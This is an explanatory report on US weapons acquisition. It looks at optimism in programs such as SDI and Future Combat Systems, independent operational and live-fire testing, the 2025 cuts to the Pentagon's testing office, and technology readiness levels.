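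Officials had much larger obstacles to dismiss with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). President Ronald Reagan launched it on March 23, 1983, with a speech that called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." *From the Archive* (Reagan, Cooper and Abrahamson, 2023) reprints the speech, in which Reagan was fairly careful about timing. He said the work would probably take decades and might not succeed before the end of the century.

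The officials in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were confident that its technical problems could be solved. Lin quotes General James Abrahamson, its first director, as saying that "we can do just about anything, technically," and that it took only the decision to try. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the goal "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problem. Weinberger had test results to judge by when he canceled the Sergeant York gun two years later, but SDI was still an idea, so nothing had yet failed. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought that nobody could ever trust the system's software.

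Officials had been confident about missile defense before. In 1966 Army Secretary Stanley Resor told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of an earlier system, Nike-X. In 1975 the Army opened one site using a descendant of Nike-X, but closed it within months because the system cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack.

Lin's other example of the can-do ethos is FCS, where managers thought they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. RAND attributes that attitude to managers at the main contractor, a team led by Boeing, so it is weak evidence about military culture. But RAND also says the Army's own managers wanted to preserve harmony with the contractor, which may have had much the same effect.

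### Competition for money

The military services compete with each other for money and missions. Lin quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who observed in 1961 that this competition becomes more bitter as budgets shrink. The competition encourages big claims, because an official who promises a small improvement is unlikely to get funding. Lin says in the interview, "Nobody gets praised by his boss for revealing problems."

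The Navy's rail gun attracted such claims. It used electric current and magnetic fields, instead of an explosive charge, to fire a projectile as far as 200 nautical miles. An official at the Office of Naval Research called it a "revolutionary leap," and a vice president at BAE Systems, a defense contractor, said it could revolutionize naval warfare. The Navy canceled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over 15 years. The barrel wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not easily supply enough power. By then the Navy preferred to spend the money on hypersonic missiles and lasers, about which others were making equally grand claims.

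Rivalry between the services is harder to link to any particular inflated promise. Lin makes general observations about this rivalry but does not trace a specific claim to it. The evidence is better for rivalry between programs. RAND reports that programs across the Army had to show a connection with FCS to keep their funding, and that FCS at times listed more than a hundred related programs. Two of them were to supply the radios and communications that the FCS network depended on. For several years, the managers of those two programs restricted their engineers from talking to FCS engineers because they worried that news of technical problems would spread.

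### Sincere and staged optimism

Some forecasts are deliberately optimistic. Lin uses the project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's term *strategic misrepresentation* for the systematic distortion of forecasts to win approval or money. Program managers have an obvious motive, since they cannot show a program's worth if someone cancels it early.

SDI's budgets show how hard it is to tell sincere optimism from a bluff. In *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (Conahan, 1991), testimony to a House subcommittee, a GAO official complained of "persistent optimism." Between 1985 and 1991, Congress gave SDI an average of 31 percent less than the administration requested, and the gap grew from 21 to 36 percent. Managers still started projects as if they would get the full amount, then had to abandon some of them. They canceled an experiment in tracking targets and pointing weapons after spending $600 million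 on it, and scaled back work on a laser after building a $72.4 million facility for it. This looks more like sincere optimism than padding the request in expectation of a cut, though the managers may have hoped that projects already under way would be harder for Congress to cut.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an official believed a forecast, because they hear only what he says in public. A manager who has talked himself into a forecast will give the same briefing as one who made it up, with the same plausible explanation for each failed test. Private records could show that a manager hid a worse forecast, but the person making the promise may not know about the problem. Some government officials who helped lead FCS's working teams told RAND that the program discouraged them from reporting technical problems to higher levels. Senior leaders may therefore have sincerely believed forecasts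 that people below them knew to be wrong.

Public promises can also be hard for the people who make them to abandon. FCS officials told Congress and the public early on that they could deploy a brigade anywhere in 96 hours. People who worked on the program complained to RAND of a "propaganda campaign" that promised more than engineers could deliver and made it difficult to relax the requirements later. An official who sincerely believed in a goal at first could end up defending it mainly because abandoning it would be embarrassing.

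### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that people are often most confident about a technology when they are close to it but do not build it. Engineers who design and test a guidance system have doubts because they know how many judgment calls went into its accuracy figures. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favor a rival weapon also have doubts. The most certain people are those in between, who are committed to the program and use its figures but have no part in producing them. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the certainty trough.

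He based the idea on interviews and historical records, and he sketched his curve rather than plotting it from measured opinions. The cases here only partly support it. FCS fits fairly well because the working teams knew of problems that their leaders did not. The Sergeant York may also fit, because the Army's reports on it became more favorable as they moved from the testers to the secretary's office, though the Defense Department disputed that reading.

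The Mark 14 torpedo does not fit the trough, because the bureau that developed it trusted it for too long, while the submarine crews who used it had good reason to doubt it. The trough may therefore apply only to users who know a weapon from reports and have not watched it fail. Builders can also be too attached to their own work, as the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen argued in a 2005 study of climate modelers.

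### Was the optimism unreasonable?

Lin's examples are mostly programs that attracted grand claims and then failed or have yet to prove themselves. They can show how optimism contributed to a failure, but not how often it does. Suppose 60 programs begin with extravagant claims and 30 with modest ones, and a third of each group fails. Someone who studies only the 20 failures in the first group will find extravagant claims every time, even though the claims made no difference to the failure rate. A fair test should also include successes, such as stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, and what their backers promised at the start.

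Programs can also fail for reasons unrelated to optimism. The Independent's *15 of the most expensive projects scrapped by the US military* reports a think tank's finding that in the 2000s the Pentagon spent $51.2 billion on 15 major programs that fielded nothing. The article attributes the cancellations largely to the Budget Control Act of 2011 and the automatic spending cuts that followed. Budget cuts can kill a sound program, but the act does not explain the cancellation of FCS, which is on the list, because Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled it two years before the act passed.

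A program that fields nothing may still have been worth some of its cost. Paul Francis, a GAO official, told a Senate subcommittee that the best parts of FCS's vision and its innovative management were worth imitating, according to Nextgov's *Future Combat Systems* (2009). In the article's summary of his view, the program "failed well rather than badly."

SDI's defenders claim much more for their program. The government spent $30.4 billion on missile defense from 1985 to 1993, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*. In 1991 it reduced the goal from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping a limited one, and Lin notes that SDI never led to the deployment of any defensive weapon. But in a 1993 paper, Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, another former director, argued that the Pentagon would have spent about the same amount on the same technologies without SDI. It had already planned to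 spend about $15 billion on them from 1984 to 1988. They credited SDI with making sensors, computers and other parts smaller, cheaper and better, and with helping to end the Cold War by persuading Soviet leaders that they could not compete.

The first argument weakens the second. If the research would have gone ahead without SDI, then SDI deserves credit only for whatever it sped up, which is hard to measure. Conahan told Congress in 1991 that GAO could say where the money had gone but not what it had bought. The claim about the Cold War deserves to be taken seriously, because Cooper and Abrahamson quote several Soviet and Russian officials on it. But a weapon can frighten an enemy without working, so the enemy's fear does not show that the technical promises were sound. Some of SDI's other supporters were plainly carried away. The Heritage Foundation's *SDI's Trillion Dollar Dividend* cites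 a forecast that commercial spin-offs would bring in $5 trillion to $20 trillion. The lower figure was about the size of the whole US economy in the late 1980s.

Some optimism is also necessary, because nobody would start a difficult project without it. Lin cites research finding that overconfident chief executives are better at exploiting opportunities for innovation, and other research finding that they overestimate the returns on their investments. Confidence seems to help as long as people keep adjusting it to results.

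People who doubt a new technology can also be wrong. In the 1970s many people doubted that what is now called GPS would work, and in 1977 GAO criticized the project because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. When the Gulf War began, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was difficult to use. Today almost every American military vehicle and weapon that moves relies on GPS, and the military worries about depending on it too much. But GPS is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

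Lin reconciles these cases with Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Early forecasts concentrate on obvious uses, some of which fail because supporting technologies are not ready. Over time, engineers fix the problems and people find uses that nobody predicted. Electricity, for example, became important in war through radios, radar and computers rather than as a way to electrocute the enemy.

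This is a useful reminder but not a reliable law. Amara did not say how long the short run lasts, so an enthusiast can describe any failure as an early setback. The claim that people underestimate long-run effects also holds mainly for technologies that survive. Lin concedes that people hear little about innovations that proved not worth the trouble.

### Telling the difference in advance

If excessive optimism means ignoring available information, a reviewer can look for it before anyone knows how a program will end. The reviewer can check whether forecasters compared the program with similar past ones, which the Army did not do properly when it set the weight limit for FCS. The reviewer can also check whether a claim comes with a date and conditions, so that it could turn out to be wrong. "We can do just about anything" has neither.

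RAND recommends that ambitious requirements have some value even if engineers only partly meet them. A rail gun with half the intended range might still have been useful, but a vehicle slightly too heavy for a C-130 cannot fly in one. The vehicle would also have been unsafe on the ground without enough armor or good enough intelligence.

Sometimes the decisive question about a weapon is how people would use it, not whether it works. The Airborne Laser was a chemical laser mounted on a Boeing 747 and designed to destroy ballistic missiles soon after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force, thought it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. Gates pointed out that it would have required a fleet of 747s "circling slowly inside enemy air space" waiting for a launch. Better laser tests would not have answered that objection, which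 anyone could have raised at the start.

The size of the commitment should also depend on the evidence. The Navy's claims for the rail gun were about as bold as the Army's for FCS. But the Navy spent an average of about $33 million a year on the gun and stopped when the problems proved too difficult, which was a reasonable price for finding out whether it would work. The Army's total spending on FCS was more than 35 times the Navy's on the rail gun, and the Army planned its future brigades around FCS before anyone had shown that the main ideas would work.

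Analysts can test some claims before engineers build anything. *Star Wars*, a case study of SDI, describes a marginal-cost analysis that compared the cost of strengthening the defense with the cost to an attacker of overcoming it. If extra missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, the attacker can always win by building more, however well each interceptor works. The analysts could not tell whether the comparison would favor the defense, but their work still tempered the claims of SDI's enthusiasts and steered research in more useful directions.

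## What did independent operational testing correct?

Independent testing gave Congress and the defense secretary a source of evidence about weapons other than the people who wanted to buy them. It helped end the Sergeant York program, and a related kind of test led the Army to change the design of the Bradley armored vehicle. But testers have never had the power to cancel a weapon, and they can seldom run enough trials to prove that one is highly reliable. The office that oversees their work has also had far fewer staff since May 2025.

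### The 1983 law

Before 1983, the service that wanted a weapon also ran its operational tests and interpreted the results. That year the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They attribute the vote to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York's early test failures.

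The law separates the director of operational test and evaluation from the officials who buy weapons. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the current statute and its amendments. The director can take concerns directly to the defense secretary or deputy secretary without anyone else's approval, see any test record in the department, and send observers to any operational test. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, presumably so that the office never has to judge its own work. An earlier version of the law had the director report to the secretary personally. Congress deleted that provision in 1993 and added the right of direct access a year later.

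Other rules protect the tests and the reporting of their results. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a contractor's employees may not help conduct the operational test of their own company's weapon unless the department also plans to have them support it in combat. The director decides how many units of a major weapon the department buys for testing. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The director's report must reach the congressional committees exactly as the secretary received it. The secretary can attach comments but cannot edit out breakdowns the way the Pentagon did in its summary sheets on the Sergeant York.

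The director's report must come before full-rate production, but it does not have to be favorable. In early 2024 DOT&E reported serious shortcomings in the F-35 fighter, and a month later the department approved full-rate production, according to Defense Daily.

The director has more leverage before the tests begin. Operational tests cannot start until the director approves the plan and its funding, and since 1986 full-rate production has had to wait until the initial operational tests are complete. The director can therefore delay a program by rejecting a weak plan. This leverage is limited because the secretary outranks the director and the president can remove the director.

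A reasonable argument for keeping the director's role advisory is that the decision to buy a flawed weapon depends partly on the threat, the alternatives and the price, and testers are not responsible for any of these. The drawback is that the report arrives after a factory is already running and a service has made plans around the weapon.

### The Bradley and live-fire testing

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries infantry into battle, along with fuel and a large amount of ammunition. In the mid-1980s the Army and its critics disagreed about how to find out what an antitank weapon would do to the soldiers inside. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) explains that the services often bought weapons based on computer estimates of their vulnerability, with little or no firing at the real thing. In 1984 the Pentagon started a program to fire Soviet munitions at American vehicles and aircraft loaded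 for combat.

GAO's *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing* found that the Army's first round of firings at the Bradley gave no realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability or of likely casualties. The Army had collected too little information, and its report left out expected casualties. It had also set test conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. The official who monitored the tests reported that most antiarmor weapons did considerable damage.

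The dispute became public in the spring of 1986. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that Air Force Colonel James Burton, a Pentagon official, said the tests were fine as far as they went but that the Army should also have fired at the Bradley under simulated combat conditions. A critic from a group that monitored Pentagon purchasing wanted to know how often the vehicle would blow up when hit. An Army spokesman replied that the Army already knew it would blow up if someone fired at it randomly. The Pentagon's director of testing also defended the Army's more systematic choice of shots.

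Suppose that only 20 of every 100 hits in battle would destroy the vehicle, by striking its fuel or ammunition. Shots drawn at random from the likely hits would then destroy about 20 percent of the vehicles, which is the figure a commander needs. Engineers could learn more from ten shots at carefully chosen points, because they would see which parts to move or protect. But the share of vehicles destroyed by those ten shots could be anything from zero to 100 percent, depending on who chose the points.

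GAO described the dispute over where to aim as a conflict between efficient and unbiased sampling, and thought the two sides could not agree until they had decided which mattered more. Choosing the shots, as the Army preferred, was a defensible way to improve the design but a poor basis for reassuring Congress about casualties.

The Army began a second phase of live-fire tests on the Bradley in March 1986 but suspended it during a dispute with the Defense Department, GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) reported that November. Production continued in the meantime. GAO estimated that the Army would have bought 5,000 of a planned 6,882 vehicles by the time the tests ended in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

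Congress made live-fire tests compulsory in October 1986. Under the U.S. Code, a major system designed to protect its users may not go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired at it with munitions it is likely to face in combat. The system must be loaded with all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would normally carry. Testers must give the most weight to casualties, and they must test early enough for engineers to correct the design before full-rate production. The law also requires lethality tests for new missiles and munitions.

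The defense secretary can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must tell Congress and explain how the department will judge the system instead. The president can suspend the law in wartime. Congress made DOT&E responsible for monitoring live-fire tests in 1994.

The Bradley tests led to changes. GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* reported that the Army decided to rearrange the ammunition inside the vehicle because of the test results. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists further improvements, including extra armor, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, new fuel storage and changes to the automatic fire extinguishers. The evidence that the tests prompted a change is clearest for the ammunition, and some of the other changes might have happened anyway.

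GAO also found that firing at fully loaded vehicles had produced several "surprises," results that nobody had predicted and that other methods might have missed. It was more cautious about the computer models. GAO thought critics had somewhat overstated how badly the models predicted damage. But supporters and opponents both claimed that the same data proved them right, because nobody had agreed in advance on what would count as a successful prediction.

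### How much a test can prove

The Army's plan for the next Bradley tests did not include a statistically significant number of rounds from some of the weapons the vehicle was likely to face, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987). This kind of shortage is common.

Suppose a missile works with probability *p* on each firing. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is *pⁿ*. If it has worked in all *n* trials, testers can calculate the lowest *p* at which such a run is still plausible, usually defined as having at least a 5 percent chance. Setting *pⁿ* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent lower confidence bound on reliability, 0.05^(1/*n*).

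If a missile succeeds in all ten trials, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its reliability is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. A missile that worked only 74 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. The missile may be excellent, but ten successes show only that it is probably more than 74 percent reliable.

| Trials, all successful | Reliability the trials support |
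|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| about 3,000 | 99.9% |

The first row describes most of the prewar evidence for the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder. One live shot sank an old submarine, which supports a claim of at least 5 percent reliability. If there were two shots and one failed, as in the Naval Submarine League's account, the figure is between 2 and 3 percent.

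To support a claim of 90 percent reliability, testers need 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one failure. Even a missile that is 95 percent reliable has only about a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure, so an official who cancels every weapon that misses once will cancel many that meet the requirement.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but often they are not. Ten missiles from one production batch, fired by one crew on the same afternoon, may share defects and are tested in the same weather, so they provide less evidence than ten independent trials.

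Estimating reliability from trials assumes that the trials represent the conditions of actual use. Tests of new Sparrow missiles, for example, showed little about how older ones would perform in combat. Covering more conditions takes more trials. To show separately that a missile is 90 percent reliable in each combination of day or night and clear air or haze, testers need 29 successes in each of the four combinations, or 116 in all.

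Finally, the design has to stay the same during testing. If engineers repair a fault after the eighth shot, the first eight shots were tests of a different missile. Some of that evidence may still be useful, but testers can't simply combine it with the results of later shots.

The Bradley's swimming exercises show how the assumptions affect the result. The vehicle was supposed to be able to swim, but some had sunk. GAO reported that after the Army installed new locking devices, about 1,000 vehicles took part in swimming exercises without sinking. If every vehicle counts as an independent trial, the lower bound on the success rate is 99.7 percent. But vehicles that crossed the same river on the same day were not independent trials, and if the exercises took place in calm water, the figure applies only to calm water.

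Few weapons are tested with hundreds of shots. Live-fire tests can destroy the vehicle, and GAO found that the main obstacle to testing was the cost and scarcity of targets. The services did not have to supply targets for the live-fire program that began in 1984, so test officials spent much of their time asking for them and often received equipment in poor condition. Even so, live-fire testing cost a very small percentage of what the weapons cost.

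Computer models can fill some of the gaps, but someone has to check them against real firings. GAO doubted that live-fire tests would ever produce enough data to validate the most sophisticated models. Many people who used the most common measure of vulnerability, the probability that a hit destroys the target, did not know that it depended mainly on engineers' judgment.

Small tests are much better at exposing common faults than at ruling out rare ones. A fault that appears in half of all shots has a 97 percent chance of showing up at least once in five shots. One that appears in 1 percent of shots has less than a 10 percent chance of showing up in ten. A few realistic shots could therefore reveal so much about the Mark 14 or the Bradley, while a short run of successes is weak evidence of near-perfect reliability.

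### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any work that the law did not require or that others already did. The order cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Only 106 of the 126 posts had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

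GAO published the number of posts in each part of the office in June 2026.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

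The posts for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126. The missing 37 probably belonged mostly to the directorates for missile defense and emerging technologies, which the reorganization abolished. By January 2026, the office had recovered to a little over a third of the full 126 posts. The cyber program had nearly all its posts back, while land warfare had about a quarter.

The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Staff cuts do not explain every removal, because some programs had finished testing and the services had canceled or merged others. DOT&E also decided that some programs no longer needed its oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* gives the example of the Army's new XM7 rifle, which stayed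 on the list for live-fire testing but not for operational testing.

Each person had more work even though the list of programs was shorter. The office had about two programs for every authorized civilian post before the cuts and almost four in January 2026. These ratios don't count military staff or the contractors the office had lost.

Hegseth argued that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The claim of redundancy has some basis, because each military department has its own test organization, and GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. In November 2025 Hegseth made a broader argument in a speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more failed purchases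 if troops got useful weapons sooner. Troops can also die because a good weapon is still waiting to be tested.

Critics replied that the Pentagon had published no analysis to support the cuts or the savings. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires, "especially the annual report." DOT&E did produce an annual report, but dated it March 2026, after the legal deadline of January 31.

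Some critics suspected another motive for the cuts. Unnamed sources told Defense News that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defense project, had helped trigger them (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). A defense official told CNN (2025) that the office did not intend to slow the project and only wanted to make sure it worked. The evidence for this motive is partial and comes from anonymous sources, and the administration also made large staff cuts elsewhere in the government.

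The June 2026 audit is better evidence of what the cuts did. GAO found that the remaining staff had more programs to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know. They had also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls." They also worried that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some tests.

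GAO's warning relies partly on interviews with people who have an interest in a larger office, and GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. But a fault that nobody has documented will not appear in an audit, and it may take a war to reveal it, as it did with the Mark 14. The lost access to data and the unfamiliar assignments are also facts about how the office works, not predictions.

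Congress has since tried to reverse part of the damage. Its defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties and authorized contracts with outside research centers to help. Congress also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected its testing work, but the office had not reported by May 2026.

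### The missing annual reports

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports, which had been on its website for years. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that on August 17 anyone with the exact addresses could still open many of the files, and it posted its own copies. At the end of August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers needed a Defense Department identity card to access the official collection. There has been no sign since then that the department has restored public access.

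A defense official said the department worried that adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible because harmless facts can sometimes reveal a sensitive one when put together. But foreign governments have had years to copy the old reports, so the concern is a better argument for writing future reports carefully than for hiding old ones. The law also requires the director to give Congress a version with no restrictions on its distribution, and POGO points to another statute that requires the department to post such reports on a public website.

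Congress can still get the reports, but outside engineers, journalists and voters can no longer easily compare what the Pentagon promises for a weapon with what its own testers found.

### Testing earlier

Some complaints about slow testing blame testers for problems that the tests only revealed. In December 2025, GAO described testing as often just the "canary in the coal mine." Programs often begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how well the weapon will do in tests. When the tests reveal faults, the schedule slips and the testers appear to have caused the delay.

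GAO still thought the Pentagon tested in the wrong way. It recommended that program managers involve testers from the start, when the managers write the plan for developing and buying a weapon. It also recommended that engineers design, test and revise the weapon in repeated cycles while its future users comment on each version. Finally, it wanted testers to have access to the contractor's digital twin, a computer model of a particular system, updated with data from the real one.

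The Pentagon's policies for urgent purchases and software already included some of these practices, but its policies for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most of its weapons spending, largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet carried out any of them.

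Earlier testing would address the main weakness of the 1983 law, which is that the director gives a verdict after most of the design decisions have been made. A fault is usually much cheaper to fix in a prototype than in 5,000 vehicles. A defense official who spoke to CNN about the 2025 cuts also said that finding problems early was cheaper and faster. Hegseth's November 2025 order to reduce test oversight and simplify requirements could help or hinder earlier testing. GAO finished its analysis before the order and did not assess it.

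Even after many cycles of testing and redesign, someone who did not help design the weapon has to test the finished version under realistic conditions before the department buys it in quantity. Each design change makes earlier successes weaker evidence of the weapon's reliability, so a program can run hundreds of useful trials and still have few on the version that troops will receive. Testers who spend years helping to improve a weapon may also become attached to it.

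## Can the maturity of a technology be measured before it is bought?

Officials can measure a technology's maturity before they buy a weapon that depends on it, but only roughly. The usual measure is the technology readiness level (TRL), a score from 1 to 9 based on what engineers have demonstrated and how realistic the conditions were. A low score is a good reason to wait, but a high score is less informative because a technology that works by itself may still fail in combination with others or against an enemy who adapts to it.

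### The nine levels

A NASA researcher devised the first readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The Defense Department began using readiness assessments in the 1990s, and the scale now has nine levels.

| Level | What people have shown so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principle |
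| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, but it is still speculative |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory tests of separate parts support the idea |
| 4 | A rough assembly of the basic parts works in a laboratory |
| 5 | A better assembly works in a simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype close to the final system works in an operational environment |
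| 8 | The finished system works under the expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system works on actual missions |

GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) illustrates the levels with an aircraft radio. At level 3, studies and some tests of the radio's elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. At level 5, engineers have built the basic parts by hand, attached them to plywood and wired them together. At level 6, a generic model has worked in a laboratory. At level 7, engineers have put the components in a case like the final one and operated the radio aboard a stand-in for the intended aircraft. At level 8, the finished radio works in the intended aircraft's cockpit alongside the other equipment, and at level 9 it has worked through several test missions.

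Moving from level 5 to level 6 mainly takes a better prototype. Assessors look for laboratory results from a prototype close to the intended performance, weight and volume, and for an explanation of how the test conditions differed from actual use. The "relevant environment" for level 6 has to simulate only the most important and most stressful aspects of that use, so a technology can reach this level without leaving the laboratory. Moving to level 7 takes a further improved prototype and results from an operational environment.

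The Navy took a new submarine periscope to the top of the scale before any program depended on it. A conventional periscope retracts through every deck, which largely dictates where designers can put the control room. In 1988 the Navy and DARPA saw advantages in replacing it with sensors connected to the submarine by cable. Tests on land brought the new periscope to level 5 in 1991. The Navy then tried it at sea aboard the *Memphis* in 1992 and 1993, and program officials counted those trials as level 9. The Navy did not make it a requirement for the Virginia class until 1995. If the periscope had failed after that, the Navy would have had to redesign the submarine drastically.

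### GAO's 1999 study

In its 1999 study, GAO examined 23 technologies that companies or military programs had adopted or tried to adopt. Nineteen came from five weapon programs and four from two companies, Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology to score how mature it had been when it entered product development. The scores ranged from 2 to 9.

GAO could report cost and schedule results for only four of the products.

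| Product | Readiness levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Engine 5, rotor 5, infrared sensor 3, helmet display 3, avionics 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT antitank weapon | Acoustic sensor 2, infrared seeker 3, warhead 3, navigation unit 3, processors 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | Solar cells 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | Adaptive cruise control 8, voice controls 8 | None | None |

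The BAT submunition was supposed to find tanks by their sound. When the program began, its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army did not build a prototype for more than six years. The manager of the Comanche helicopter program worried that its infrared sensor and avionics would not be ready in time and asked to relax the requirements. The officials who set them thought the manager too cautious and told GAO they would not take no for an answer. Ten years after the Comanche program began, neither the sensor nor the avionics had passed technology readiness level 5.

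The companies were more patient. Ford's engineers worked on voice controls for over ten years before the company began developing a car that included them. Hughes had a working solar cell by 1985 but kept it in research for years because the materials and test equipment for producing it were not ready. Waiting shortened the later stage of product development, when delays cost more, although it did not make the technologies mature any faster.

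Military managers had reasons to be less patient. The Pentagon usually funded its research organizations only up to about level 5, so the practical way to finish a technology was to put it into a weapon program with a larger budget. A program could also attract money by promising performance no existing weapon offered. Once the program was under way, a manager who asked for another year to fix a technology risked losing the funds for the next phase.

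GAO recommended that the Pentagon use readiness levels, or something similar, throughout the department. It said key technologies should reach the equivalent of level 7 before officials commit to the cost and schedule of developing and producing a weapon. It also said research organizations should take technologies to at least level 6 before handing them over, and program managers should be able to refuse immature ones. The Pentagon generally agreed but replied that managers could already refuse them, although GAO had found that rigid requirements often left managers no choice.

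### How strong is the link to cost?

GAO's 2020 guide reprints the table to compare products that began with mature technologies to those that began with immature ones. The comparison adds no new evidence because it uses the same four products, which had 13 technologies in total.

With only four products, the two most mature would be the two without overruns one time in six even if maturity had nothing to do with overruns. Those two products were also commercial, and the two late and costly ones were military, so we cannot use the figures alone to separate the effect of maturity from other differences between a car and an attack helicopter. GAO noted that the Army had changed the Comanche's scope, funding and pace for reasons other than maturity.

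GAO's method adds to the doubt. The agency chose companies known for developing products quickly, and weapon programs of which some had problems and some did not. The managers scored their technologies in hindsight, and a manager whose program ran late may remember its technologies as less mature than they seemed at the time.

A comparison within the Comanche program avoids some of these problems because the four technologies compared went through the same budget changes. The engine and rotor, which started at level 5, had fewer difficulties than the avionics and infrared sensor, which started at level 3. The engine and rotor also did not add significantly to the overruns.

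In 1999, two programs with more mature technologies, the Virginia submarine and a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, were within 15 percent of their cost and schedule estimates, but it was too early to call either a success. The amphibious vehicle later had serious reliability problems, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2011.

The 2020 guide describes other programs that began too early. Halfway through the planned development of the Army's Future Combat Systems, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. A weather satellite program started with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature. GAO picked these cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often starting with immature technologies leads to bad outcomes.

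Starting development with immature technology can also be less risky if the program has a backup. The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft entered development with none of its four critical technologies mature, but each had a mature backup that would meet the minimum requirements. After an assessment in 2006, the Navy changed its list of critical technologies. The contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and the contractors expected delays of 7 to 14 months, but GAO thought the assessment had probably identified the risks in time to limit the damage.

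Immaturity could still plausibly cause overruns. An engineer who finds in a laboratory that a sensor is too heavy can redesign it. If the engineer finds this out after the Army has designed a helicopter around the sensor, other parts may have to change too. The evidence justifies waiting for a demonstration, but it is too thin to predict how much money waiting will save.

### The demonstration rule

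Congress wrote a weaker version of GAO's standard into law for Milestone B, the decision that lets a major program enter engineering and manufacturing development. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), a program could not pass until the official making the decision certified that its technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment. That corresponds to level 6, one below what GAO recommends, so the radio in GAO's example could qualify before anyone had tried it in an aircraft.

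The official had to base the certification on an independent review, required in part by the 2009 reform act. But the official could waive the rule if it would hinder the department's ability to meet critical national security objectives. GAO reported in 2020 that the official then had 30 days to send Congress the reasons in writing. For newer programs, the official was usually the acquisition executive of the military department managing the program, so the service that wanted the weapon could exempt it from the rule.

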